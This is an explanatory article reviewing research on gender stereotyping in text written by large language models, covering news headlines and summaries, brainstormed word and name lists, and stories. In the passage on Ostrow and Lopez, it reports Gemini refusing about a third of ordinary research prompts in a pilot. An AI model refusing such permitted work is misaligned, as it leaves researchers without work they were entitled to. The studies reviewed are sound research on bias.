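# Gender stereotyping in headlines, brainstormed ideas and stories written by large language models

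## What gender stereotyping in generated text means

Gender stereotyping in text written by a large language model means that the text follows general beliefs about women and men when the request gives no reason for it. A model may make the nurse a woman every time it is asked for a story about one. Asked for present ideas, it may suggest telescopes for a nephew and craft kits for a niece, even though it has no information about either child's tastes.

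### How a model comes to write this way

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast quantity of books, web pages and conversations. If that text has more female nurses than male ones, the model learns that "she" is the more likely pronoun for a nurse, just as it learns grammar and spelling, without anyone writing a rule about it. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design*, an introductory article by the doctoral student Jacqueline Rowe, gives "chairman" and "headmaster" as words that similarly tie leadership to men.

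In post-training, which comes next, developers use example answers and ratings to turn a text predictor into something that carries out requests. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, did this in three stages. They trained it first on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared the model's stories about workers at each stage because people widely assume that post-training reduces social bias, but the evidence is mixed. Post-training can also make a model's writing less varied, according to several studies cited by Rios-Sialer (2026) in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*.

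A model can give many different answers to the same request. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word and the software draws one, so repeating a request usually produces a different text. Rios-Sialer pictures the model as a tree of all the texts it could produce, with a probability on every branch. Each answer is one path through that tree. A single story with a male surgeon is therefore almost no evidence of bias, but male surgeons in 97 out of 100 stories would be a pattern.

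Researchers therefore generate a lot of text. Gadhia and colleagues generated 19,200 short narratives about workers in only 15 occupations. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) planned 67,200 bedtime stories for sons and daughters. They needed about that many because the gap they report in words of action and achievement is under three words in a thousand, too small for a parent to notice when reading one story aloud.

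### Stereotype, trope and bias

A gender stereotype is a generalised belief about what women or men are like or should do. The United Nations definition, which the Luxembourg government's *Stereotypes* glossary quotes, covers attributes, the roles people have and the roles they "ought" to have. Birga (2015), in *Judicial Gender Stereotyping and Women's Access to Justice*, distinguishes the belief from stereotyping, which is the practice of applying it to an individual. For example, "women are nurturing" is a stereotype, and a model applies it if the prompt gives only a heroine's name, Anna, and the model writes her as someone who comforts everyone.

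A trope is a stock character, plot or phrase that recurs across many texts. Some tropes include a gender stereotype by definition, such as the damsel in distress. Others become stereotyped through casting, such as the evil genius, who is usually a man although the role doesn't require it.

Researchers measure gender bias as a systematic difference in generated text when only the gender in the request changes. If a hundred stories for a daughter contain fewer inventors than a hundred stories for a son, that is a gender bias, even if no single story contains an objectionable sentence. A bias can also run against the stereotype, with more female engineers than male ones. Whether a difference does harm is a separate judgement. The Luxembourg glossary describes the harm as limits on people's abilities, education and careers, which a word count cannot show.

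### Agency and communion

Psychologists describe much of the content of gender stereotypes using two dimensions, agency and communion. Agency concerns goals and getting things done, while communion concerns relationships. *Mapping gender stereotypes* (Sánchez-Rodríguez, Moreno-Bella and García-Sánchez, 2023) divides agency into assertiveness and competence, and communion into warmth and morality. The traditional stereotype makes men agentic and women communal. In one of the rating studies in *Stereotype Content at the Intersection of Gender and Sexual Orientation*, participants rated "women" higher than "men" on communion (3.96 versus 3.22) and lower on agency (3.36 versus 3.79). The pattern was limited to these general categories and to heterosexual women and men. Bisexual women, for example, scored no higher on communion than men did.

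Social role theory holds that the two profiles come from the roles people observe. They see women doing care work and men in charge, and infer that women are caring and men commanding. The stereotype should therefore change as roles do, but it has changed only in part. Sánchez-Rodríguez and colleagues cite a comparison of 1983 and 2014 that found people still rated women as more communal and men as more agentic. They also cite work suggesting that people now see women as more competent than they used to, so today's gap may lie mainly in assertiveness. Their own survey fits this. In it, 750 people from a university community in southern Spain, mostly young and mostly women, listed what women have in common, and the words that clustered were "intelligent", "strong" and "hardworker".

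Counting words from a list can miss a stereotype if the list pools competence with assertiveness. A heroine who is clever and diligent but never gives an order will score well on such a list, although she still fits the stereotype that women are unassertive.

### Where gender enters a request

A request can indicate the gender of the person in the text (the subject), the person the text is for (the recipient) or the person typing (the user). If it doesn't indicate a gender, the model supplies one. These invented requests show each case for each kind of task.

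| How gender enters | Headline | Brainstorming | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request states the subject's gender | "Write a headline about a woman who won the mayoral race" | "List ten adjectives for a male boss" | "Write a story about a girl who gets lost" |
| The request states the recipient's gender | "Write a headline on pensions for a men's magazine" | "Suggest ten birthday presents for my niece" | "Write a bedtime story for my son" |
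| A name implies the user's gender | "I'm Emily. Write a headline for my blog post on saving" | "I'm Jake. Give me five ideas for a side job" | "I'm Emily. Write me a story to read on the train" |
| The request leaves gender open | "Write a headline about a surgeon who saved a passenger" | "Invent five names for the chief executive in my novel" | "Write a love story about a nurse" |

For the first three routes, researchers use matched prompts, which are two requests that are identical except for the gender cue. The University of Edinburgh article gives the example of two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the decisions differ systematically, only gender can explain the difference. Muthukumarana and colleagues combined routes by varying both the recipient (daughter or son) and the storyteller (mother, grandfather, aunt and so on), so they could compare fathers'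 stories for sons with mothers' stories for sons.

The fourth route has no counterpart text to compare with. Gadhia and colleagues call it "gender-assumed", and they call requests that state the subject's gender "gender-given". They had a second model read each story and label the main character's gender. Headlines provide less evidence on this route than stories do, because a headline can be short enough to mention no gender.

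### Three faults

The simplest form of gender stereotyping is in who appears. If nearly all the surgeons in a model's stories are men, the stories mostly leave out women as surgeons, however they portray the men. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) calls this omission and treats it as a harm in its own right.

How generated text describes people is a separate question from who appears in it. *Laissez-Faire Harms* distinguishes stereotyping from subordination, in which characters from some groups appear in the weaker position, for example as the struggling student and never the star student. Including more women does not fix how they are described, since a model can write many female characters and give them all the same temperament.

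The remaining fault concerns what the model offers different recipients when it writes for someone. Muthukumarana and colleagues state the principle that, when a request leaves interests and preferences unspecified, changing the recipient's gender should not systematically restrict the capabilities, activities or roles in the stories offered. This still permits personalisation, so a parent who mentions that the girl loves horses should get a story about horses. The fault occurs when the word "daughter" alone leads to horses and "son" would have led to a rocket. The researchers caution that their word counts can show that stories differ in line with a stereotype, but showing that the stories restrict possibilities takes further evidence about how the words function in the plot.

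### Why open-ended tasks leave more room

A stereotype in a story is harder to spot than a wrong answer to a factual question, such as the boiling point of water, because a story has no single correct version. The model has to supply a hero, a setting, a problem and somebody to solve it, and it tends to fill in whatever the request leaves out with the likeliest continuation. Muthukumarana and colleagues point out that the request "Write a bedtime story for my daughter" does not specify whether the child prefers astronomy or animals. A stereotype can fill any such gap, and the result will still read as a good story. Headlines fall between factual answers and stories, because the article fixes the facts but the writer still chooses which fact leads and whether to mention that the new chief executive is also a mother of three.

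Older tests of bias mostly close these gaps. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (Sabir and Sharma, 2025) uses sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]" and compares the probabilities a model gives to the pronouns. The Edinburgh group's benchmark pairs "I vacuumed the entire house" with "he said" and "she said". Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they isolate one association at a time. They don't measure what a model does when it can write two hundred words freely, and they may not predict it either. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lum and colleagues that found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and scores on realistic long-form tasks, including bedtime stories.

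### The human record

Stereotyped storytelling is much older than language models. *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (Gala, Khursheed and colleagues, 2020) measured it with data from TV Tropes, a website where volunteers catalogue recurring devices in fiction. The dataset contains about 30,000 tropes, with 1.9 million examples from about 40,000 films, television programmes and books.

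To score a trope for gender, they joined its description and all its examples into one document and counted the words that matched a list of 222 male–female pairs, such as "actor" and "actress". With *f* female words and *m* male words, the raw score is

*d* = [*f* / (*f* + *m*)] ÷ 0.32

where 0.32 is the female share of gendered words in the whole collection. A trope with 64 female words in every hundred gendered ones thus gets a *d* of 2. The final "genderedness" score restates *d* as a number of standard deviations from the average trope, with female-leaning tropes positive. The damsel in distress scores 2.7 and the evil genius −1.3, and the site's examples of evil geniuses include 108 men and 15 women.

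The 0.32 sets the zero point at the existing skew, so a trope counts as neutral when about a third of its gendered words are female. Scores run from −1.84 to 4.02. If those ends belong to tropes with only male words and only female words, as seems likely, a trope that mentions women and men equally would score about 1.1, halfway between them. The researchers call anything above 1 "highly gendered", so an even split would count as strongly female.

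Their best-known finding is that male-leaning tropes cover a wider range of topics than female-leaning ones. They took a balanced set of the most male-leaning and most female-leaning tropes and ran a topic model, a method that groups words that tend to occur together, with 75 topics. Of these, 45 leaned male and 30 leaned female. The male topics included spaceships and weapons, religion, skill and genius, and money. The female ones included marriage, looks, nudity, pregnancy and food. Even tropes about evil divide this way, with "evil army" and "evil corporation" on the male side and "evil eyeshadow" on the female.

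The set was balanced, so a surplus of male tropes cannot explain the surplus of male topics. But the researchers chose the total of 75 topics, and topics differ in size, so the lists of words are more persuasive than the ratio of 45 to 30. The word-matching was also less accurate for female examples than for male ones. The site reflects its contributors, and among 256 whose profiles gave gender and age, 64% were male and the median age was 20. The study is good evidence about how enthusiasts catalogue popular fiction, but somewhat weaker evidence about fiction itself.

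### What should the output match?

When a request leaves gender open, a count of women and men in the output means little without a standard for what it should be. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in some trade, and a model makes 35% of its fictional workers in that trade women. The model over-represents women compared with labour statistics but under-represents them compared with an equal split. If the standard is human writing, the answer depends on whose writing is used.

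Anyone can look up labour statistics, which makes them a useful baseline. Gadhia and colleagues use the 2025 averages of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) uses similar figures alongside people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, since a job's image and its workforce can differ. The argument for using labour statistics is that generated text should not give readers a false picture of who does which jobs. One objection is that fictional characters need not match the real workforce. Another comes from social role theory, which holds that the unequal division of work produces the stereotypes, so a model that copies this division also reproduces the cause of the stereotypes.

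The figures also differ between countries and do not exist for many parts of life. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) handles both problems by surveying people in each country. For domestic activities, where labour figures do not apply, the paper checks the survey answers against outside polls and household surveys. The correlation was 0.94, which is reassuring, though it is based on only eight comparisons across four countries.

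Human writing is the natural baseline for a writing tool because it shows whether the model stereotypes more than the writers it stands in for. Sometimes it is the only baseline available: there are no official statistics on the gender of fictional animals, so *Neutrality Bites* (2026) compares models' animal stories with 1,327 that people completed. People left the cat without a gender in about 53% of their stories and the bear in about 43%. But human writing is neither fair nor uniform. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), which studies masculine words used for people in general, compared models with two collections of human text. The models' bias fell between the two, so they look biased compared with one collection but not the other.

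One argument for an equal split between men and women is that if the user said nothing about gender, any lean comes from the model. A 50% standard also needs no survey and applies in every country. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), a study of generated pictures, uses parity alongside labour data. But parity can look absurd for a story set in a monastery, and it leaves out characters who are neither male nor female. It also has to hold within each job, because a model that makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man can reach 50% overall.

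Rios-Sialer argues that no universal reference exists, and that whoever measures diversity must state which differences matter and to whom. That seems right, but some outputs are skewed by any baseline. For example, a model that makes every nurse a woman overrepresents women even relative to labour statistics. Matched prompts avoid much of the disagreement over baselines because each text is compared with its counterpart. They can show that sons get more adventure than daughters in bedtime stories without anyone first deciding how much adventure a story should contain. For the same reason, they cannot show which of the two stories should change.

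## Experiments on headlines and short news text

A headline summarizes an article of several hundred words in about ten, so it leaves out almost everything the article reports about a person. Stereotyping is hard to catch because the headline can be true whichever facts it includes. If a model's headline about a female chief executive leads with her children, a fact-checker will pass it, and someone who reads only that headline can't know what the same model would have written about a man.

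Nobody seems to have published a study that scores gender in headlines written by language models. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) comes close. In it, a model writes headlines in the style of the website Upworthy, using one of four strategies: summarise the story, withhold a detail to create curiosity, play up the emotion or address the reader directly. A model also labels each article by topic, tone and need for specific detail, but not by the gender of the people in it. The example of video titles for users called John and Amanda, discussed under real chatbot requests, varies the user's gender, not the subject's. The best evidence therefore comes from one-sentence news summaries, which are not much longer than headlines and require a similar choice of facts, though they are not written to attract clicks.

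### What a stereotyped headline looks like

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, took three definitions of gender bias in news from earlier research and gave them to different groups of participants. Under the visibility definition, an article is biased if it quotes people of one gender more, treats them as experts more often or makes them the main actors. Under the stereotyped description definition, it is biased if it describes the same behaviour differently by gender, for example as confidence in one person and aggression in another. The third definition covers irrelevant attention to looks, family or likeability, as when a report gives a paragraph to a lawyer's dress and one line to her arguments.

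The researchers wrote these definitions for whole articles, but they carry over to headlines fairly well. Here is an invented pair, for an invented article about the head of a shipping company who has three children and has bought a rival after a year of talks:

- Daniel Hale's version: "Hale wins year-long fight for rival shipping line"
- Diana Hale's version: "Mother of three charms rival into shipping deal"

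The headline about Diana fits all three definitions. It leaves out her name and job, describes her negotiating as charm, and mentions her children. Only the word "charms" goes beyond the facts, and an editor could probably defend it.

Visibility is the hardest of these to judge from a single headline, which often has room for only one person. Measuring it requires counting across hundreds of headlines, for example how often they name the woman and how often they name the man when the article features both.

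The definition of gender bias also changes the result. Wessel and colleagues had 354 people in the United States rate news articles for gender bias on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 2.33 with the visibility definition and about 2.0 with either of the others. On the same task, the average rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted about three times as far between definitions as the human average did. Researchers who use a model to score headlines could therefore reach a different conclusion just by switching definitions.

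People given the same definition barely agreed with each other about gender bias either. Their agreement score was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 for political bias. Asking coders whether a headline mentions someone's children is probably safer than asking whether it is biased.

### How a matched-pair headline test would work

The test starts from an article that mentions its subject's job, family and appearance, so the model can use any of them in a headline without inventing anything. The researcher makes two versions of the article that differ only in the person's first name, pronouns, titles and words such as "father" and "mother". A model then writes 200 headlines for each version from the same prompt. The researcher replaces names and gendered words in the headlines with neutral placeholders, so the coders don't know which version each headline came from.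 The coders then record whether each headline includes the person's name, job, family and appearance.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

| The headline mentions | Man's version (of 200) | Woman's version (of 200) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 164 | 138 | −13 |
| Job | 150 | 144 | −3 |
| Family | 6 | 30 | +12 |
| Appearance | 0 | 2 | +1 |

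With 200 headlines per version, the three-point gap for jobs has a margin of error of almost nine points, so it is not evidence of a real difference. The 12-point gap for family has a margin of about five and a half points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The headlines also omit the woman's name more often than the man's, by 13 points with a margin of about eight.

Even so, 170 of the 200 headlines about the woman don't mention her family. An editor who asks for one headline will usually see nothing wrong, and the rewriting tools described under remedies will usually miss the pattern too if they check one text at a time.

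All 400 headlines concern a single article, and a model might treat a shipping deal differently from a court case. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, ran a similar test on summaries and measured how much the choice of articles affects the results. For Pegasus, one of the models they tested, the uncertainty range on one score was 0.35 to 0.40 when they resampled the gender assignments within the same articles, but 0.14 to 0.50 when they resampled the articles. Two headlines for each of 200 articles would therefore make a better test than 400 for one. The names should vary as well, since a first name also suggests age, class and ethnicity.

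### One-sentence summaries: SummaryBias

Steen and Markert's test later became known as SummaryBias. They took 683 newswire articles and built two test sets, each with 20 versions of every article, by changing first names, pronouns and titles. In the mixed set, half the people in each article were women and half were men, so the two genders competed for space in the summary. In the single-gender set, everyone in an article had the same gender. They tested seven models: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which are older models built for summarising, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot.

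They first asked whether a summary was more likely to mention a man from the article than a woman. If *p* is the probability that the summary mentions a person of a given gender, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the score is

inclusion bias = (odds for the favoured gender ÷ odds for the other gender) − 1

A score of 0 means equal treatment, and all seven models scored 0.04 or less. The middle-sized Llama 2's score rose to 0.71 when the researchers told it to focus on the women in the text, which shows that the measure can detect bias.

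This result is encouraging about who gets mentioned, at least in a short summary of one article. Steen and Markert caution that news is an easy case, because a summariser can do well by following the opening of the article, where journalists put the most important people. A model writing a catchy headline has more freedom to use details from later in the article.

However, the models' summaries sometimes named people who weren't in the article, and most of these invented people were men. The researchers measured how far the gender split among them departed from 50:50, with an even split scoring 0 and an all-male cast scoring 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so roughly 81% to 94% of the invented people were men. The middle-sized Llama 2 added 545 men and 35 women.

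Most of the people the models added to summaries were real, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. The models filled in famous names from the period of the articles, and sometimes restored the original name the researchers had replaced. BART and Pegasus also credited some summaries to real CNN or BBC contributors, most of them men. This bias seems to come from male-dominated news that the models memorized in training. Headlines leave less room for extra people, but a model could still add the wrong first name to a surname.

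To check whether the summaries differed in any other way, Steen and Markert masked names and pronouns and tested whether a simple program could predict from the remaining words if the article had been about women or men. The program was right about 61% to 62% of the time for BART's summaries and 52% to 55% of the time for Llama 2's, compared with 50% for guessing.

The summaries that differed most included the closest thing to a stereotyped headline in this literature. The version of BART trained on BBC news wrote "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, mostly when someone was appointed to a powerful job. It wrote "first man" once and never wrote "first male". It once called Melissa Levin a company's first female executive, although that information was not in the article. When the same article had a man's name, the model only reported the appointment.

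The phrase presents a woman in charge as an exception, and here it was also made up. But it was rare in the single-gender set of 13,660 articles, and the researchers found no similar pattern in the other six models.

### The same test on newer models

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on eight newer models in October 2025 as part of *HALF*, a set of fairness tests for uses that range from medicine to chatbots. They used one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles. They told each model that it was a professional journalist and asked for a one-sentence summary, which is closer to headline writing than the original task was.

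The summaries were scored on gendered words, inclusion and invented people, and 0 is the fairest result for each. The first score is the gap between the male–female balance of gendered words in the summaries and the balance in the articles. The other two follow Steen and Markert's formulas. The last column of the table converts the score for invented people into the share of those people who belonged to the more common gender.

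| Model | Gendered words | Inclusion | Invented people | Share from the more common gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 | 95% |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 | 79% |
| Llama 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 | 88% |
| Llama 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 | 76% |
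| Llama 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 | 92% |

The inclusion scores are again small. The worst, o4-mini's 0.088, means that if the model mentioned people of one gender 50% of the time, it mentioned people of the other about 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 stands out for shifting the balance of gendered words by nearly 13 percentage points. The scores don't show direction, so we can't tell from the table whether GPT-4.1 used more male words or more female words than the articles did.

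The score for invented people measures their gender split and doesn't depend on how many there are. Mekky and colleagues treat Claude's 0.500 as a sign of weak factual reliability, but that doesn't follow from the formula. A model that invented two people in 1,366 summaries, both men, would get the worst possible score, while one that invented hundreds of men and as many women would get a perfect score. Mekky and colleagues don't report how many people the models invented, so these scores are hard to use for comparing models.

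The designs also differ. In the pairs Mekky and colleagues describe, everyone in an article has the same gender, so women and men never compete for a mention in the one sentence, whereas they could in Steen and Markert's mixed set. That competition matters a lot for headlines, because the headline of an article about a married couple's company may name only the husband.

HALF gives news summaries its lowest weight for harm, on the grounds that readers can usually go to the original article. That argument is weaker for headlines, because many people read only the headline. The newest of the eight models dates from May 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the models people use now.

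Summarizing more personal material leaves more room for interpretation than summarizing news. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) tested models on interviews in which Americans told their life stories, and found gender bias, including stereotypes against men expressing emotion.

### What human-written news can serve as a baseline for

Steen and Markert counted gendered words in a large collection of BBC articles and found that 74% were male. The female share was 14% in articles about sport and 36% in articles about family. These figures are one possible human baseline, but they are for whole articles, and headlines could be more or less balanced.

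Even a good count of human headlines would be an unreliable standard, because women and men appear in different kinds of story. Steen and Markert showed this with a deliberately sexist summariser, which picked the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and those with the most female words from family articles. They measured how far its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were from an equal split of male and female words. It scored 0.02, while a program that picked sentences at random scored 0.15. The sexist program looked fairer because the extra female words from family articles brought the overall share closer to half.

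A better baseline would come from asking journalists to write headlines for the same pairs of swapped articles. Journalists also write "first woman", sometimes for good reason, since an appointment can be news because no woman has held the job before. If they used the phrase as often as a model did, the model would only be following journalistic convention. The phrase would still be an error when the article didn't support it, even if journalists used it too.

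*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares human and model-written news summaries for framing rather than gender. It counts a summary as framed if its wording or choice of facts pushes one interpretation of the event. Pastorino and Moosavi had three OpenAI models label 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, produced by 27 systems, and corrected the rates using experts' labels on 320 of them. Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than the human summaries did, especially in politics, where the human rate was already about 53%. The result shows that capable models add their own emphasis to very short news text. It doesn't show that the emphasis follows gender, because a summary that calls a budget a gamble would presumably count as framed, as would one that leads with a politician's children.

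### An earlier experiment: articles written from headlines

In *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2023) compared how models and journalists treat gender in news articles. They collected 8,629 articles that The New York Times and Reuters published between December 2022 and April 2023, gave the headlines to seven models and had them write articles from the headlines. They compared each generated article with the original.

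The word-level measure is the difference between the original article and the model's version in the share of gendered words that were female. If the share was 40% in the original and 25% in the model's version, the difference was 0.15. For the sentence-level measure, sentences about women and sentences about men were scored from −1 to 1 for how positive they were, and the larger of the two gaps between model and journalist was used. The document-level measure is calculated like the word-level one, but with the share of topics that related to women or men. The table gives the average differences. Its last column shows how often the model's version had a lower female share, counting only originals with some female words.

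| Model | Words | Sentences | Documents | Lower female share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 69% |
| GPT-3 (curie) | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 56% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 56% |
| ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Cohere | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 59% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 62% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models discriminated against women, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. The first three columns show only that the models' articles differed from the originals, and two journalists writing from the same headline would also produce different articles.

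The last column does show a direction, but the selection of articles raises its percentages. It covers only originals with some female words, which have a higher female share than the average original. A second article on the same headline would tend to have a lower female share, closer to the average, even if a fair-minded person wrote it. This probably doesn't explain Grover's 74%, but it might explain the 56% or 57% for the GPT-3 models and ChatGPT.

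The models' sentences about women also showed little hostility. They were more negative than the journalists' sentences in fewer than half of the articles for every model except GPT-2, where the share was 51%.

Fang and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's low score for words to its training on human feedback, a form of post-training. Their best comparison is with the davinci version of GPT-3, which is the same size but lacks that training. ChatGPT was slightly closer to the originals on words but slightly further away on topics, so the benefit is small and doesn't appear on every measure.

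The study also tested what happens when a user wants a biased article. Each model was told to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, which ChatGPT described in its replies as a belief in male superiority. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests, and the other six models never refused. Among the articles ChatGPT did write, the instruction raised the proportion with a lower share of female topics than the original from 26% to 60%. For the other models, this proportion rose by at most four percentage points or fell.

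Part of ChatGPT's rise may come from which requests it accepted. The 11% it accepted are probably not a random sample of headlines, and the researchers compared the resulting articles with those from ordinary prompts in general. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a jump of 34 points. A model that follows instructions well can write more slanted news on request than an older model that barely follows them.

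## Experiments on brainstormed ideas, names and descriptions

People often ask a chatbot for short items to choose from, such as ten names for a character, five words to describe a colleague or slogans for a savings account. These requests are useful to researchers because one reply contains several items. A hundred lists of ten names provide a thousand names, compared with only a hundred headlines from the same number of replies, and it is easy to count how many of the names are women's.

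Counting items has two drawbacks. A list gives no context, so "strong" counts the same whether the user is describing a weightlifter or a widow. A count also doesn't show which item the user picks. Suppose a model suggests five women's names and five men's for a surgeon in a novel, and always lists a man's name first. The list is balanced, but if most users take the first name, most of their fictional surgeons will be men. None of the experiments below recorded what users chose.

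### Words for women, men and nonbinary people

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked three models from 2023 and 2024 for five keywords describing members of each of seven groups. They also asked 97 people recruited online the same question. The table gives three of the five most frequent keywords for three of the groups.

| Who answered | Women | Men | Nonbinary people |
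|---|---|---|---|
| People | emotional, caring, weak | strong, leader, confident | confused, weird, brave |
| GPT-3.5 | compassionate, empathetic, nurturing | competent, assertive, traditional | inclusive, diverse, empathetic |
| Gemini 1.5 | nurturing, empathetic, emotional | strong, rational, independent | fluid, creative, brave |
| Llama 2 | vulnerable, brave, creative | intelligent, confident, friendly | gender fluidity, androgyny, expressiveness |

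"Nurturing" was in the top five for women from all three models and from the human participants. But the models were asked how other people view each group, and told that their own beliefs were of no interest. Their answers therefore show that they can report the stereotype, but not whether they apply it.

Ostrow and Lopez also used five creative prompts. In three, they asked the model to imagine a member of a given group, or to imagine being one, and write a description. In the other two, they asked for a story about such a character and for a character description to use in a story. They then looked for words that each model used unusually often for one group. For women these included "kindness" (GPT-3.5 and Gemini), "grace" (Gemini) and "waist" (Llama 2). For men, all three models overused "shoulders", and GPT-3.5 also overused "courage" and "dragon". Some of the words ran against gender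 stereotypes, such as "power" for women and "family" for men. With only 50 texts per group, a couple of stories could be enough to put a word like "dragon" on the list.

Human participants' top keywords for nonbinary people were mostly negative, while the models' were flattering. But the models' creative texts about nonbinary characters often focused on hardship, which a keyword list can miss. One character "often felt misunderstood", and other people whispered about them. Ostrow and Lopez object that such texts present pain as the most representative part of these characters' lives. They had turned off the models' safety settings after Gemini refused about a third of the prompts in a pilot, so an ordinary user might have got a refusal instead.

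A simpler prompt that doesn't mention what others think produces similar gendered words. In *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful*, Lim and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) asked for ten words for a first name such as Rebecca. The words for women's names included "nurturing", "gentle" and "caring", while those for men's names included "assertive", "leader" and "ambitious". They show the results as word clouds without counts, so the size of the gap is unknown. They also judged the stories they collected from GPT-4 to be less biased than other kinds of output. That makes sense, because a name alone gives the model almost no information except gender.

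The gender gap in descriptions remains when the prompt includes the person's job. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024), Zhao, Ding and colleagues had GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 pick ten words from a fixed list to describe people such as Joseph, a 20-year-old male doctor, or Ashley, a 20-year-old female doctor. They tested 20 jobs in six languages. In nearly every combination of model and language, the models chose communal words more often for women and words for outstanding people more often for men.

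Zhao and colleagues also asked for two-line dialogues. When a woman spoke to a woman, the most common topic was a casual greeting. When a woman spoke to a man, she mostly complained, for example that he had forgotten her birthday again.

### Model-written sentences about women and men

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B instructions that other researchers had written for paid workers. For each photo caption, the model had to write one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that is false. For a caption about two women hiking, GPT-4's false sentence put them in a swimming pool. Each model wrote over 130,000 sentences this way.

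To find the words that went with each gender, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log [ *p*(both words) / ( *p*(first word) × *p*(second word) ) ]

Suppose that out of 10,000 sentences, 1,000 contain "woman" and 50 contain "baking". If the words were unrelated, about a tenth of the baking sentences, or five, would contain "woman". If 20 do, that is four times as many as expected, and the PMI is 2, the base-2 logarithm of four. A PMI of 0 means no relationship, and a negative PMI means that the words appear together less often than expected.

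PMI favours rare words. A word that appears in only three of the 10,000 sentences, always with "woman", gets a PMI of 3.3 and outranks "baking". Proebsting and Poliak therefore dropped word pairs that occurred fewer than three times and tested the rest for statistical significance. GPT-4's top words were "ballgown" for "woman" and "spiderman" for "man", but neither association was statistically significant.

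The words that passed are still stereotyped. For "woman" they include "oven", "cookies" and "dress" from GPT-4, "makeup" and "knitting" from Llama 2, and "cradling" and "baby" from Mistral. For "men" they include "football" and "gym" from GPT-4 and "boxing", "sparring" and "fighting" from Mistral. The paid workers' sentences contained similar stereotypes, with "makeup" and "knitting" for "woman" and "compete" for "men".

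There were exceptions. When the caption mentioned a woman, "scientist" was among the top words in the true sentences from Llama 2 and Mistral, though it didn't pass the significance test.

The captions describe real photographs, so the prompts about women and men differ in more than gender. If more of the women were photographed in kitchens, a model would write more about ovens for women even if it had no bias of its own. Proebsting and Poliak left out words that were already in the caption, but a model could still infer an oven from a caption that doesn't mention one. Swapping "woman" and "man" in every caption and rerunning the models would show how much of the pattern comes from the photographs.

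### Names for people in different jobs

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) gave four models the same 45 occupations in several formats. In one, the model completed a sentence such as "The cashier received compliments for" with a male or female pronoun. In another, they asked the model for ten first names for a cashier, and repeated the request ten times.

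They then plotted the share of women in the model's answers for each job against the share of women in that job in the US workforce, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means the model's share rises as fast as the real one, and a slope of 0 means the job makes no difference. The slopes ran from 0.69 to 0.90 for completed sentences and from 0.35 to 0.59 for names, so the models varied gender by job much less when they suggested names.

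In a third format, the model was asked which of two versions of a sentence was more likely, one with "his" or one with "her". The table shows the values on GPT-4o's fitted lines for two jobs at opposite ends of the range.

| Task | Women among plumbers | Women among childcare workers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual US workforce | 2% | 94% |
| Complete the sentence | 4% | 73% |
| Suggest ten names | 20% | 52% |
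| Choose the likelier sentence | 69% | 99% |

The same model made plumbers almost all men or mostly women, depending on how the researchers asked. Döll and colleagues conclude that the format mattered more than the choice of model. They suggest that names came out more evenly because each reply contained ten of them, so the model could balance the list. Their sample list for a cashier supports this, as it alternates between women and men throughout: Emily, John, Sarah, Michael, Jessica, Carlos, Aisha, David, Linda, Samuel.

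Two details of the method also widened the gap. For the sentence tasks, the researchers set randomness close to zero, so a model with a slight preference for "he" would write "he" every time. For the names, they counted each unisex name as half male and half female, which pulled the result towards an even split. Two-thirds of GPT-4o's names for designers were unisex.

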